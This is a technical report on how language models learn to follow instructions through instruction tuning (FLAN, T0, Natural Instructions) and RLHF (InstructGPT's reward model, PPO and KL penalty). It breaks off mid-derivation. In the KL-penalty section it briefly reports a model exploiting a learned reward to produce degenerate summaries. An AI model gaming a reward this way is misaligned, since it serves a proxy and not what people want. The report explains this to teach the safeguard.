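# Instruction Tuning and RLHF: How Language Models Come to Follow Instructions With and Without Human Feedback

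## Text continuation, instruction following and the kinds of training signal

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for turning a language model that continues text into one that carries out requests. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large corpus, which is called pretraining and produces a base model. Post-training is any later training that shapes how the model responds to users. RLHF became the best-known part of post-training after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Lambert (2025) recalls in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF drew much of the field's interest in early 2023, but says it is now one component among several. Models can follow instructions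 without RLHF, although the old association can lead people to assume otherwise. The phrase "trained with RLHF" also combines several claims, any of which can be true without the others.

### What a base model does with a request

A person reads "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" as a request, but for a base model, trained only to extend documents, it is the opening of a document. The prompt doesn't establish what kind of document that is, so the next lines might be a recipe, or they might be "Give me a recipe for cake", because a sentence of that form could easily come from a list of similar sentences. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the cake continuation to illustrate the problem.

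*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, shows the same thing in real outputs from the base model GPT-3. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story requests, one about a child with an imaginary friend. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of a list in it, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options lettered A to D, as in an exam, and stopped there. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior but did not select among the outputs, and GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time.

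Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on "a random webpage".

Base models that fail to follow instructions often have the knowledge they need. Lambert gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly began with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

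### Next-token prediction and supervised finetuning

The pretraining objective explains this behaviour. A language model breaks the probability of a text with $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, into a product of next-token probabilities,

$$p_\theta(w_1 \dots w_n) = p_\theta(w_1)\, p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make the corpus as probable as possible, or equivalently to make the sum of minus the logs of these next-token probabilities as small as possible. The formula has no term for helpfulness or truth. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this an objective mismatch: the model learns the statistics of language, and the user wants a particular goal met.

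Cleaning up the corpus does not remove the mismatch. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers and then explain the mistakes. A base model that continues an exam question with a wrong answer and then a correction has produced a plausible textbook page.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. Developers collect $k$ pairs of an instruction $x_i$ and a good response $y_i$, and continue training the base model to minimise

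$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to each response given its instruction, averaged over the examples. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole response has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so its loss is $-\log 0.09$, or about 2.4. Raising any of the three probabilities lowers the loss. When the pairs consist of instructions and responses to them, SFT is called instruction tuning, whether a person or a model wrote the responses.

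Instruction tuning uses nearly the same method as pretraining. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, from the web edition of Lambert's textbook, stresses that the loss function is the same, except that developers mask the instruction so only the response tokens count toward the loss. They also wrap each pair in a fixed format, with special markers for the user's turn and the model's turn. Chan and colleagues think these markers matter a good deal, because in the finetuning data the text after the model's marker is always meant to fulfil the instruction, so the marker indicates what kind of document the model is continuing. The finetuned model still predicts next tokens, but after that marker the likely continuation of a request for tiramisu is a recipe.

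### Behaviour, objective and source

"Trained with RLHF" can describe what a model does, the objective used to train it, or who or what supplied the training signal.

The first is about behaviour. A model follows instructions if it carries out requests and meets any explicit constraints in them. Anyone with access to the model can test this without knowing how it was trained.

The question about the objective separates imitation from reward. Under imitation, the training data contains a target text and the loss pulls the model towards it, token by token. Under reward, the model produces its own response, something scores that response, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable:

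$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{response} \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(\text{instruction}, \text{response}) \,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over responses the model generates. In practice, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A reward can push the model away from bad responses as well as towards good ones, which training on good examples does not do directly. When OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, the score came from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer.

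As for the source, people can supply the signal by writing answers or by judging answers that a model wrote. Other models can do either job, and programs can check a response for, say, the right number at the end. Objective and source vary independently, so they make a grid:

| Source of the signal | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| People writing answers | SFT on human demonstrations | A reward inferred from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) |
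| People judging outputs | SFT on the outputs people rated highest | RLHF in the narrow sense |
| Models | SFT on responses another model wrote (distillation) | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback |
| Programs | SFT on responses that passed a check | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |

A model's behaviour does not show where it belongs in this grid, because models from many of the cells could write a competent tiramisu recipe. Many models were also trained in stages that fall in different cells. OpenAI, for example, trained InstructGPT first on human demonstrations and then against a reward learned from human rankings.

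### Two senses of "without human feedback"

The grid also shows why "without human feedback" is ambiguous. In the weaker sense, it means that no person judged the model's outputs. The stronger sense also requires that no person wrote demonstrations for the model, so the whole post-training signal came from other models or from programs. A model finetuned only on answers that people wrote by hand meets the weaker definition but not the stronger one, so an experiment that establishes the weaker claim doesn't necessarily establish the stronger.

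Neither sense covers pretraining. All of these models first learned from an enormous body of human writing, which includes people asking questions and others answering them. Recent corpora may not be entirely human-written, since Chan and colleagues list synthetic datasets among the ordinary ingredients of pretraining, though the models that generate such data themselves learned from human text. Hewitt and colleagues add that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. To guard against this, they ran their experiments on two base models. They had no assurance that Llama-2-7B's corpus was free of deliberate instruction data, but they had been told that the developers of the weaker OLMo-7B-Feb2024 had not intentionally included any. A "base model" of the 2020s may therefore have been trained on a fair number of demonstrations before post-training starts.

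### How much the term RLHF covers

Researchers disagree on what counts as RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserve the term for methods that combine three processes: people evaluate model outputs, a reward model learns to imitate those evaluations, and optimisation moves the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a broader definition. They include any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning agent, whether the feedback consists of comparisons, corrections or comments in plain language, and they do not require a separate reward model. They also acknowledge that definitions in this area are not universally agreed.

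Sources disagree on whether demonstrations count as human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues leave imitation learning out of their survey and contrast demonstrations with feedback, because a demonstrator has to perform the task nearly as well as possible while a judge only has to recognise a better attempt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, is looser. It names RLHF as its technique and lists labelers' demonstrations alongside their rankings as the data, but later describes RLHF as using human preferences as a reward signal, which demonstrations are not. A model finetuned only on human-written answers is therefore a product of human feedback in OpenAI's looser usage, but not in Kaufmann and colleagues'.

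Others apply "RLHF" to any training on human ratings. This usage is disputed when a model generates many responses, people rate them, and developers finetune the model on the top-rated ones. Some people call this reinforcement learning because the loop moves the model towards highly rated behaviour, especially if developers repeat it. Critics object that the loss is ordinary SFT. If raters pass everything above some bar, the model learns to resemble a typical passing answer, and the training doesn't push it to do better. Both descriptions of the procedure are correct, but if it is called RLHF, a reader can't tell from the name whether there was a reward model. This report uses the narrow sense because it loses less information. From here on, human feedback means human judgements of model outputs, and RLHF means reinforcement learning against a reward learned from such judgements.

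### Measuring instruction following

There is no clear line between following an instruction and failing to follow it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge before they measure anything. Each of the common measures uses its own criterion.

The oldest measure of instruction following is accuracy on unseen tasks. Researchers finetune a model on some language tasks, phrased as instructions, and test it on tasks they held back, such as answering questions about a passage. The answers are known, so scoring is easy and requires little judgment. But most requests have no single correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use of OpenAI's models, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Accuracy is also hard to interpret for a base model because, as Chan and colleagues argue, a wrong continuation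 may not be an attempt to answer.

Human preference win rates are used to evaluate responses to open-ended requests. Labelers compare two models' responses to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. It depends heavily on the comparison model. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The win rate also depends on the labelers. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, and they had to guess what users wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves. The final evaluation also told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the win rate does not measure instruction following alone. To measure it more directly, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers record separately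 whether each output attempted the correct task and whether it met the constraints in the instruction.

AlpacaEval replaces human labelers with a language model that picks the better response. This makes comparisons fast and cheap, and it can detect large differences in behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of themselves, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The base models won 2.4% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 4.7% for OLMo-7B-Feb2024, while models that gave reasonable responses tended to score above 10%. However, a high win rate can reflect the judge model's bias towards a certain style. Longer, chattier answers did well enough that AlpacaEval's developers added a correction for length, and Lambert describes a run of papers whose small models beat or approached GPT-4 on such leaderboards but did not perform as well in real use.

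Programs can check some constraints without a judge, and IFEval is the best-known benchmark built on this idea. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) gives an example of such a check, though not one from IFEval. The instruction asked Gemma, a Google model, for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, and a word count showed that the response had only 344. That result is objective, but it covers only length. The recipe also told the cook to mix crushed ladyfingers with milk and drain off the excess, and a 600-word response containing that dubious step would have passed the check.

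## 2021 to 2022: finetuning on many existing tasks written as instructions

A model can only perform a task it never saw in training if something in the prompt identifies the task. In 2021, three research groups used written instructions to do this. They took existing labelled datasets, rewrote the items as requests, finetuned a language model on the mixture and tested it on tasks left out of the mixture. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, called this instruction tuning. They wanted to improve zero-shot performance, where the prompt describes the task but gives no solved examples. GPT-3 often did much better with few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a few solved examples.

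### Turning a dataset into instructions

Wei and colleagues at Google sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. They then wrote ten templates for each dataset by hand. A template is a request with gaps, which a program fills from each record in the dataset. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive.

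In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another. Each record in the CommitmentBank dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. In one, the premise is a transcript of someone who watches television while riding an exercise bike and ends by saying, "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The hypothesis is "she really enjoys it", and the label is "contradiction". The template prints the transcript, followed by the question "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?", the word OPTIONS, and the permitted answers (yes, no, or impossible to say). The target response is "No", and finetuning on this record makes that answer more probable.

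Listing the options makes the model's answers easier to score. Without the list, a model might split its probability among "no", "not really" and "she doesn't", and a researcher who compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" could misread the answer. Wording the task as an instruction also helps with new tasks. T5, an earlier Google model, received NLI records as the dataset's abbreviation followed by the two sentences. A model can learn what an abbreviation means through finetuning, but it can't infer the task from the abbreviation of an unfamiliar dataset.

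Wei and colleagues mixed all the datasets, with at most 30,000 examples from each so that the largest did not dominate. They finetuned for 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the pretraining steps.

They held out whole clusters of tasks for testing. To measure performance on NLI, they trained a version of the model without any NLI datasets, and also without paraphrase detection because it is so similar. The exercise bike example then became a test item. They trained a separate model in this way for each cluster they tested. Earlier work had often counted a task as unseen when only that particular dataset was missing from training, so a model could have been trained on nearly identical tasks.

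### What FLAN could do

FLAN was finetuned from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, LaMDA-PT continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It scored near zero on most generation tasks when the prompt was an instruction, so Wei and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts, which resemble ordinary text with a gap at the end. This made the comparison with FLAN fairer than testing LaMDA-PT on FLAN's own prompts would have.

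FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 was zero-shot, and on ten when it was few-shot. These counts use the template that worked best on a separate development set. Averaged over templates, FLAN scored 77.4% on OpenbookQA (four-way multiple-choice science questions), against 57.6% for GPT-3 and 41.8% for LaMDA-PT. On French-to-English translation, FLAN scored 35.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and LaMDA-PT scored 7.2. But LaMDA-PT reached 34.7 when the prompt included five solved examples. The base model could already translate, and finetuning mostly made it do so in response to a plain request.

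Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already looked like text continuation. On seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which ask for the end of a sentence or story, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. FLAN also failed at some simple requests. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

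### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Wei and colleagues then varied the number of tasks. They held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and closed-book questions (general-knowledge questions with no passage to consult), and finetuned on one to seven other clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one added almost 10% on average. Adding templates for the same datasets made almost no difference, although they had used ten to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

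Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for the three smaller models, which had between 422 million and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity.

They also removed the instructions from finetuning. One version of the model was finetuned on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Another was finetuned with the task and dataset name in front of each input. The scores below are for held-out tasks.

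| Prompts in finetuning | Prompts in testing | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

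The drop from 55.2 to 37.3 overstates the benefit of instructions, because the inputs-only model was given instructions for the first time in the test. In the last row, the prompts have the same form in finetuning and testing, and the gap to FLAN is about eight points. Names scored higher than instructions only on NLI, and that high score comes largely from CommitmentBank, whose test set has just 56 items.

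### T0

BigScience, an open research collaboration, reached similar results with a much smaller model, T0. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that base models can do new tasks because learning to predict web text already gives them some practice at many tasks. For example, some web pages list trivia questions with their answers. They asked whether training a model explicitly on many tasks would work better.

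Sanh and colleagues finetuned an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an encoder-decoder model in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. Its developers had first pretrained it to restore missing stretches of text, and then trained it further on next-token prediction. The full collection had 62 datasets covering 12 tasks. Sanh and colleagues held out four tasks from a single model instead of training one model per held-out task. The four were NLI, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion and word sense disambiguation.

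The prompts came from 36 people at 24 institutions who answered an open call. Contributors had to write grammatical prompts that a fluent English speaker new to the task could understand, but could otherwise write them however they liked. One prompt for paraphrase detection is written as if by an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score across prompts but had only one published score per dataset for GPT-3. To see how much GPT-3 depended on wording, they tested it with ten prompts for one NLI dataset. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt OpenAI had used and about as well as guessing with the other nine, with a median of 53% on a two-way choice.

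The FLAN and T0 results differ in two ways. More prompts per dataset improved T0, while extra templates barely affected FLAN. Finetuning also helped a T0 model with only 3 billion parameters but harmed a FLAN model with 8 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons, T5's different pretraining and the greater variety of their prompts, but tested neither. The size threshold that Wei and colleagues found applies to their models and data, not to instruction tuning in general.

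T0 had the same weakness as FLAN on text continuation. It scored 33.65% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Its score rose to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt.

### Longer instructions and more tasks

The FLAN and T0 teams wrote short prompts for existing datasets. A few months before FLAN, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) instead used the detailed guidelines that researchers write for crowd workers when building datasets. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, they collected the guidelines from nine datasets and split them into 61 small tasks with 193,000 examples, a collection they called Natural Instructions. A full instruction can include a definition of the task, things to avoid, and good and bad answers with explanations. Independent annotators who read the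 instructions did the tasks correctly more than 96% of the time.

They finetuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an output shares with the reference answer in the same order. BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them. Separate BART models trained directly on each test task averaged 66, so the instructions closed about a third of the gap. Training on more tasks improved BART's score only when the prompts included instructions.

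Mishra and colleagues stressed that BART beat GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times larger, which scored 24. But this result depended on the bad answers in the prompts. Without them, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART only to 35. The GPT-3 they tested also may not have been a base model, because they used an OpenAI engine called davinci-instruct, and the name suggests that OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions. Mishra and colleagues list it as "not fine-tuned", meaning that they did not finetune it themselves.

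*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 1,600 tasks. Its standard English setup uses 757 tasks for training and 119 unseen tasks in 12 categories for evaluation (*Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions*, 2023). Wang and colleagues trained a family of T5 models called Tk-Instruct on the collection. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, compared with 32.3 for T0.

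Google scaled up both the model and the data. For Flan-PaLM (2022), it instruction-tuned PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters. *The Flan Collection* (2023) presents Flan 2022, a training set that combines the most popular public collections, including those behind FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct, and adds new templates and a mix of prompt formats. Finetuning on Flan 2022 gave better results than finetuning on the earlier collections. The resulting model also beat OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Meta, including on the held-out benchmarks MMLU (exam questions) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks).

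### What people contributed

FLAN and T0 depended on much human work. Annotators labelled the records, translators and journalists wrote many of the longer target texts, and researchers and volunteers wrote the templates. For Natural Instructions, the researchers who built the original datasets had already written the guidelines. One of the paper's authors then put them into a common format, and another checked them.

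FLAN and T0 were finetuned only to predict the target text in each dataset. No one ranked or rated their responses to create training data, and neither model used a reward model or reinforcement learning. Some of the labels are human opinions, such as whether two questions mean the same thing, but those opinions were about texts that already existed.

Adversarial NLI, one of FLAN's datasets, comes close to human feedback on a model's responses, because people wrote its examples with a model in the loop and tried to fool it. FLAN trained on this dataset except when NLI was the held-out task. But the model people tried to fool was not the one FLAN finetuned, and the labels record how two sentences relate, not how good a response was.

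These models met only the weaker definition of "without human feedback", because people had supplied most of the answers the models learned to imitate.

### Learning the task or learning the answer format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, proposed that much of the improvement on unseen tasks comes from learning what an answer should look like. Many researchers had taken high scores on these tasks as evidence that the models had learned to follow instructions. But on a yes-or-no test, a finetuned model that always answers "yes" or "no" gets about half the marks by chance, while an untuned model that answers with a paragraph gets none, even if the paragraph is sensible.

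Kung and Peng worked mainly with a Tk-Instruct model of 770 million parameters. In one experiment, they reduced the task definitions to the permitted answers. Under one original definition, the model had to choose which of two sentences made a story incoherent and answer 1 or 2. The simplified version listed only the labels 1 and 2. For tasks without a fixed set of answers, they removed the definition entirely. Models trained and tested on the simplified definitions did almost as well as models given the original ones.

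In another experiment they kept the definitions but replaced the answer in each task's solved example with a wrong one in the right format. With up to 50 training records per task, the models learned about as well from these misleading examples as from correct ones. At 200 records, the models given correct examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng also built a baseline that picks at random from the permitted answers. Before instruction tuning, the model gave a permitted answer to 27% of classification questions and got 12.78% right. After finetuning with a single record per task, it gave a permitted answer 97% of the time and got 43% right, close to the random baseline's 42.6%.

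### How much of the result survives

The random baseline accounts for nearly all of the gain on classification tasks when training data is scarce, but not for the whole effect of instruction tuning. With 200 records per task, Kung and Peng's own model reached 52%. FLAN scored 77.4% on OpenbookQA, far above the 25% that guessing would give, and picking from a list of labels can't produce a passable French-to-English translation.

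T0's results are also hard to explain by answer format alone. Sanh and colleagues scored whichever permitted answer T0 thought most probable, so it could not lose marks for giving an answer outside the list. T0 still beat its own base model, on the same prompts, on every held-out dataset. Kung and Peng found that format errors had lowered T0's score on Super-NaturalInstructions, where it gave a permitted answer to only about 65% of classification questions and got 34% right. When forced to choose from the permitted answers, it got 51% right, well above chance and above their small Tk-Instruct model at 47%. Part of the large gap that Wang and colleagues reported between Tk-Instruct and T0 was therefore due to format.

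Kung and Peng's models may have managed with simplified definitions because each prompt still contained two solved examples, which often make the task obvious. The definitions were also simplified in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on full definitions ignores them. Kung and Peng tested that by removing the definitions from the prompts given to Alpaca, a model that its developers had finetuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Its ROUGE-L score on generation tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, while its accuracy on classification fell by only about three points. Alpaca evidently used the definitions when writing text and needed them much less when picking a label.

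Kung and Peng's test on T0 is harder to dismiss, since T0's prompts contain instructions but no solved examples. They retrained a 3-billion-parameter T0 on simplified prompts, and it scored 60.69, against 61.93 with the originals. One possible reason is that standard classification tasks are easy to recognise. For example, only a few questions would fit a prompt that contains two sentences and the labels yes, no and maybe.

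Mishra and colleagues found that adding the definition to a one-line prompt raised BART's classification score from 7 to 50, as one would expect if the definition helped mainly by revealing the labels. But on tasks that asked for a small change to a text, the list of things to avoid raised the score from 34 to 58, even though such a list contains no labels. Sanh and colleagues reported that prompts help but made no claim about why.

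So the behaviour is real, but the early experiments do not show that models worked out each task by reading its instruction as a person would. For classification, much of the gain came from learning to answer in the expected form. Kung and Peng did not test models above 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger base models may already partly understand instructions before finetuning.

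### Mostly labels and short answers

The datasets also limited what these models could learn. Researchers had built the datasets for automatic scoring, which favours tasks with one correct answer. Of FLAN's 62 datasets, 23 involve translation, summarisation or turning structured data into sentences, and these longer outputs mostly restate material in the prompt. Nearly all the other datasets require a label or a short answer. Few of the tasks resemble a request for advice, a plan or a story.

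Wei and colleagues cut off target responses at 256 tokens, and Tk-Instruct could produce at most 128, so a 600-word recipe would be too long for both limits. To get the story about a carrot that they published, Wei and colleagues sampled sixteen outputs from FLAN with a minimum length and kept the most probable. They also left summarisation out of their evaluation because most of the source documents were too long for the model's input.

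Testing on held-out tasks could not reveal this weakness, because those tasks came from the same kinds of dataset as the training tasks. A model could do well on all of them and still be poor at open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up more than half of what OpenAI's customers asked for. OpenAI therefore compared the FLAN and T0 data directly with its own human-feedback data.

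## 2022: InstructGPT and training on human judgements

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. They used SFT on answers written by people, trained a reward model on human rankings of model-generated answers, and then applied reinforcement learning against that reward model. OpenAI had used the same method in 2020 to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In human evaluations, a 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation model trained this way beat a 12-billion-parameter one trained only with SFT. InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for.

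### Prompts from customers

Customers seldom sent plain requests to GPT-3, so OpenAI needed a model that people would give instructions to before it could collect realistic ones. Labelers wrote the first prompts. They made up some tasks freely, wrote others as an instruction with several solved examples, and based the rest on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI finetuned an early InstructGPT model on labelers' answers and says it deployed the model in January 2021. Customers tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. OpenAI kept their prompts and drew most of the later training data from them, using at most 200 per user. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training set.

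Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to do the labeling, chosen partly for how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. The labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
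|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Finetuning on demonstrations

One labeler's prompt gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asks for a shopping list. The demonstration is a single line listing nine ingredients.

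Most demonstrations were similarly short. Half the answers to labeler-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. The 13,000 prompts were also less varied than their number suggests. When a labeler had written an instruction with several solved examples, the researchers made several training prompts from it, each with a different sample of those examples.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The models' loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after one epoch, but labelers gave higher ratings to models trained for longer. A model can get worse at predicting the exact words of one person's answer and still write answers that people like. The researchers therefore chose the final SFT models by their reward-model scores, which predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

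### The reward model

A labeler who ranks $K$ responses supplies $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, one for each pair. Ranking four responses gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced several hundred thousand comparisons. Most of the ranked responses came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

The reward model is a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters whose output layer returns one number instead of token probabilities. Call this number $r_\theta(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. If $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred in a pair and $y_l$ is the other, training minimises

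$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two rewards into a predicted probability that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. If the reward model scores one response 1 point above another and the labeler agreed, the loss for that pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeler preferred the other response, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the labeler's order.

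This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. A reward of 3 means only that a response should be preferred to one with a reward of 2, not that it is good. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shifted the scores so that labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

When the researchers shuffled all the pairs of responses together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared in many pairs. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. They also used the 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT models of every size, since training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

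To check whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of the labelers it was trained on, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the preferences in the group they had not seen, compared with 72.4% for labelers they had trained on. Both figures are close to 73%, the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

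### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last step, the language model writes a response to a customer's prompt, and the reward model scores it. People contribute to this step only through the reward model, which they helped to train. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model. PPO compares each score with a prediction from another network, the value function. It makes the response's tokens more probable if the score was higher than predicted and less probable if it was lower, and it limits how much one update can change their probabilities. Training used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

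The full objective is

$$\max_\phi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi_\phi}\left[ r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[ \log \pi_\phi(x) \big].$$

$\pi_\phi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the finetuned model it started from. The term with $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. If the model gives a response twice the probability that the SFT model gave it, the penalty subtracts $\beta \log 2$ from that response's reward. Averaged over the model's responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The last term is next-token prediction on text from GPT-3's pretraining corpus. Ouyang and colleagues call the models trained without this term PPO and those trained with it PPO-ptx. "InstructGPT"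 normally refers to PPO-ptx.

The KL penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. It learned from a limited range of responses, and reinforcement learning can find unusual ones that it scores too highly. OpenAI demonstrated this with summaries in 2020 by weakening the penalty. For a Reddit post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, a heavily optimised model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, optimising the learned reward generally improves real quality early in training and then damages it.

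InstructGPT's labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with $\beta = 2$. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and the researchers used 0.02. Another way to limit how far a model drifts is to stop training once it has moved a set distance from its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the choice between the two methods often makes little practical difference.

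### What the KL-penalised objective favours

Without the pretraining term, the best possible model under this objective has an exact formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents the result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the algebra line by line. Take a single prompt and drop it from the notation. The objective is then a sum over all possible responses:

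$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)} \right].$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The expression under $\pi(y)$ is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1 across responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, makes it one:

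$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ into the objective gives

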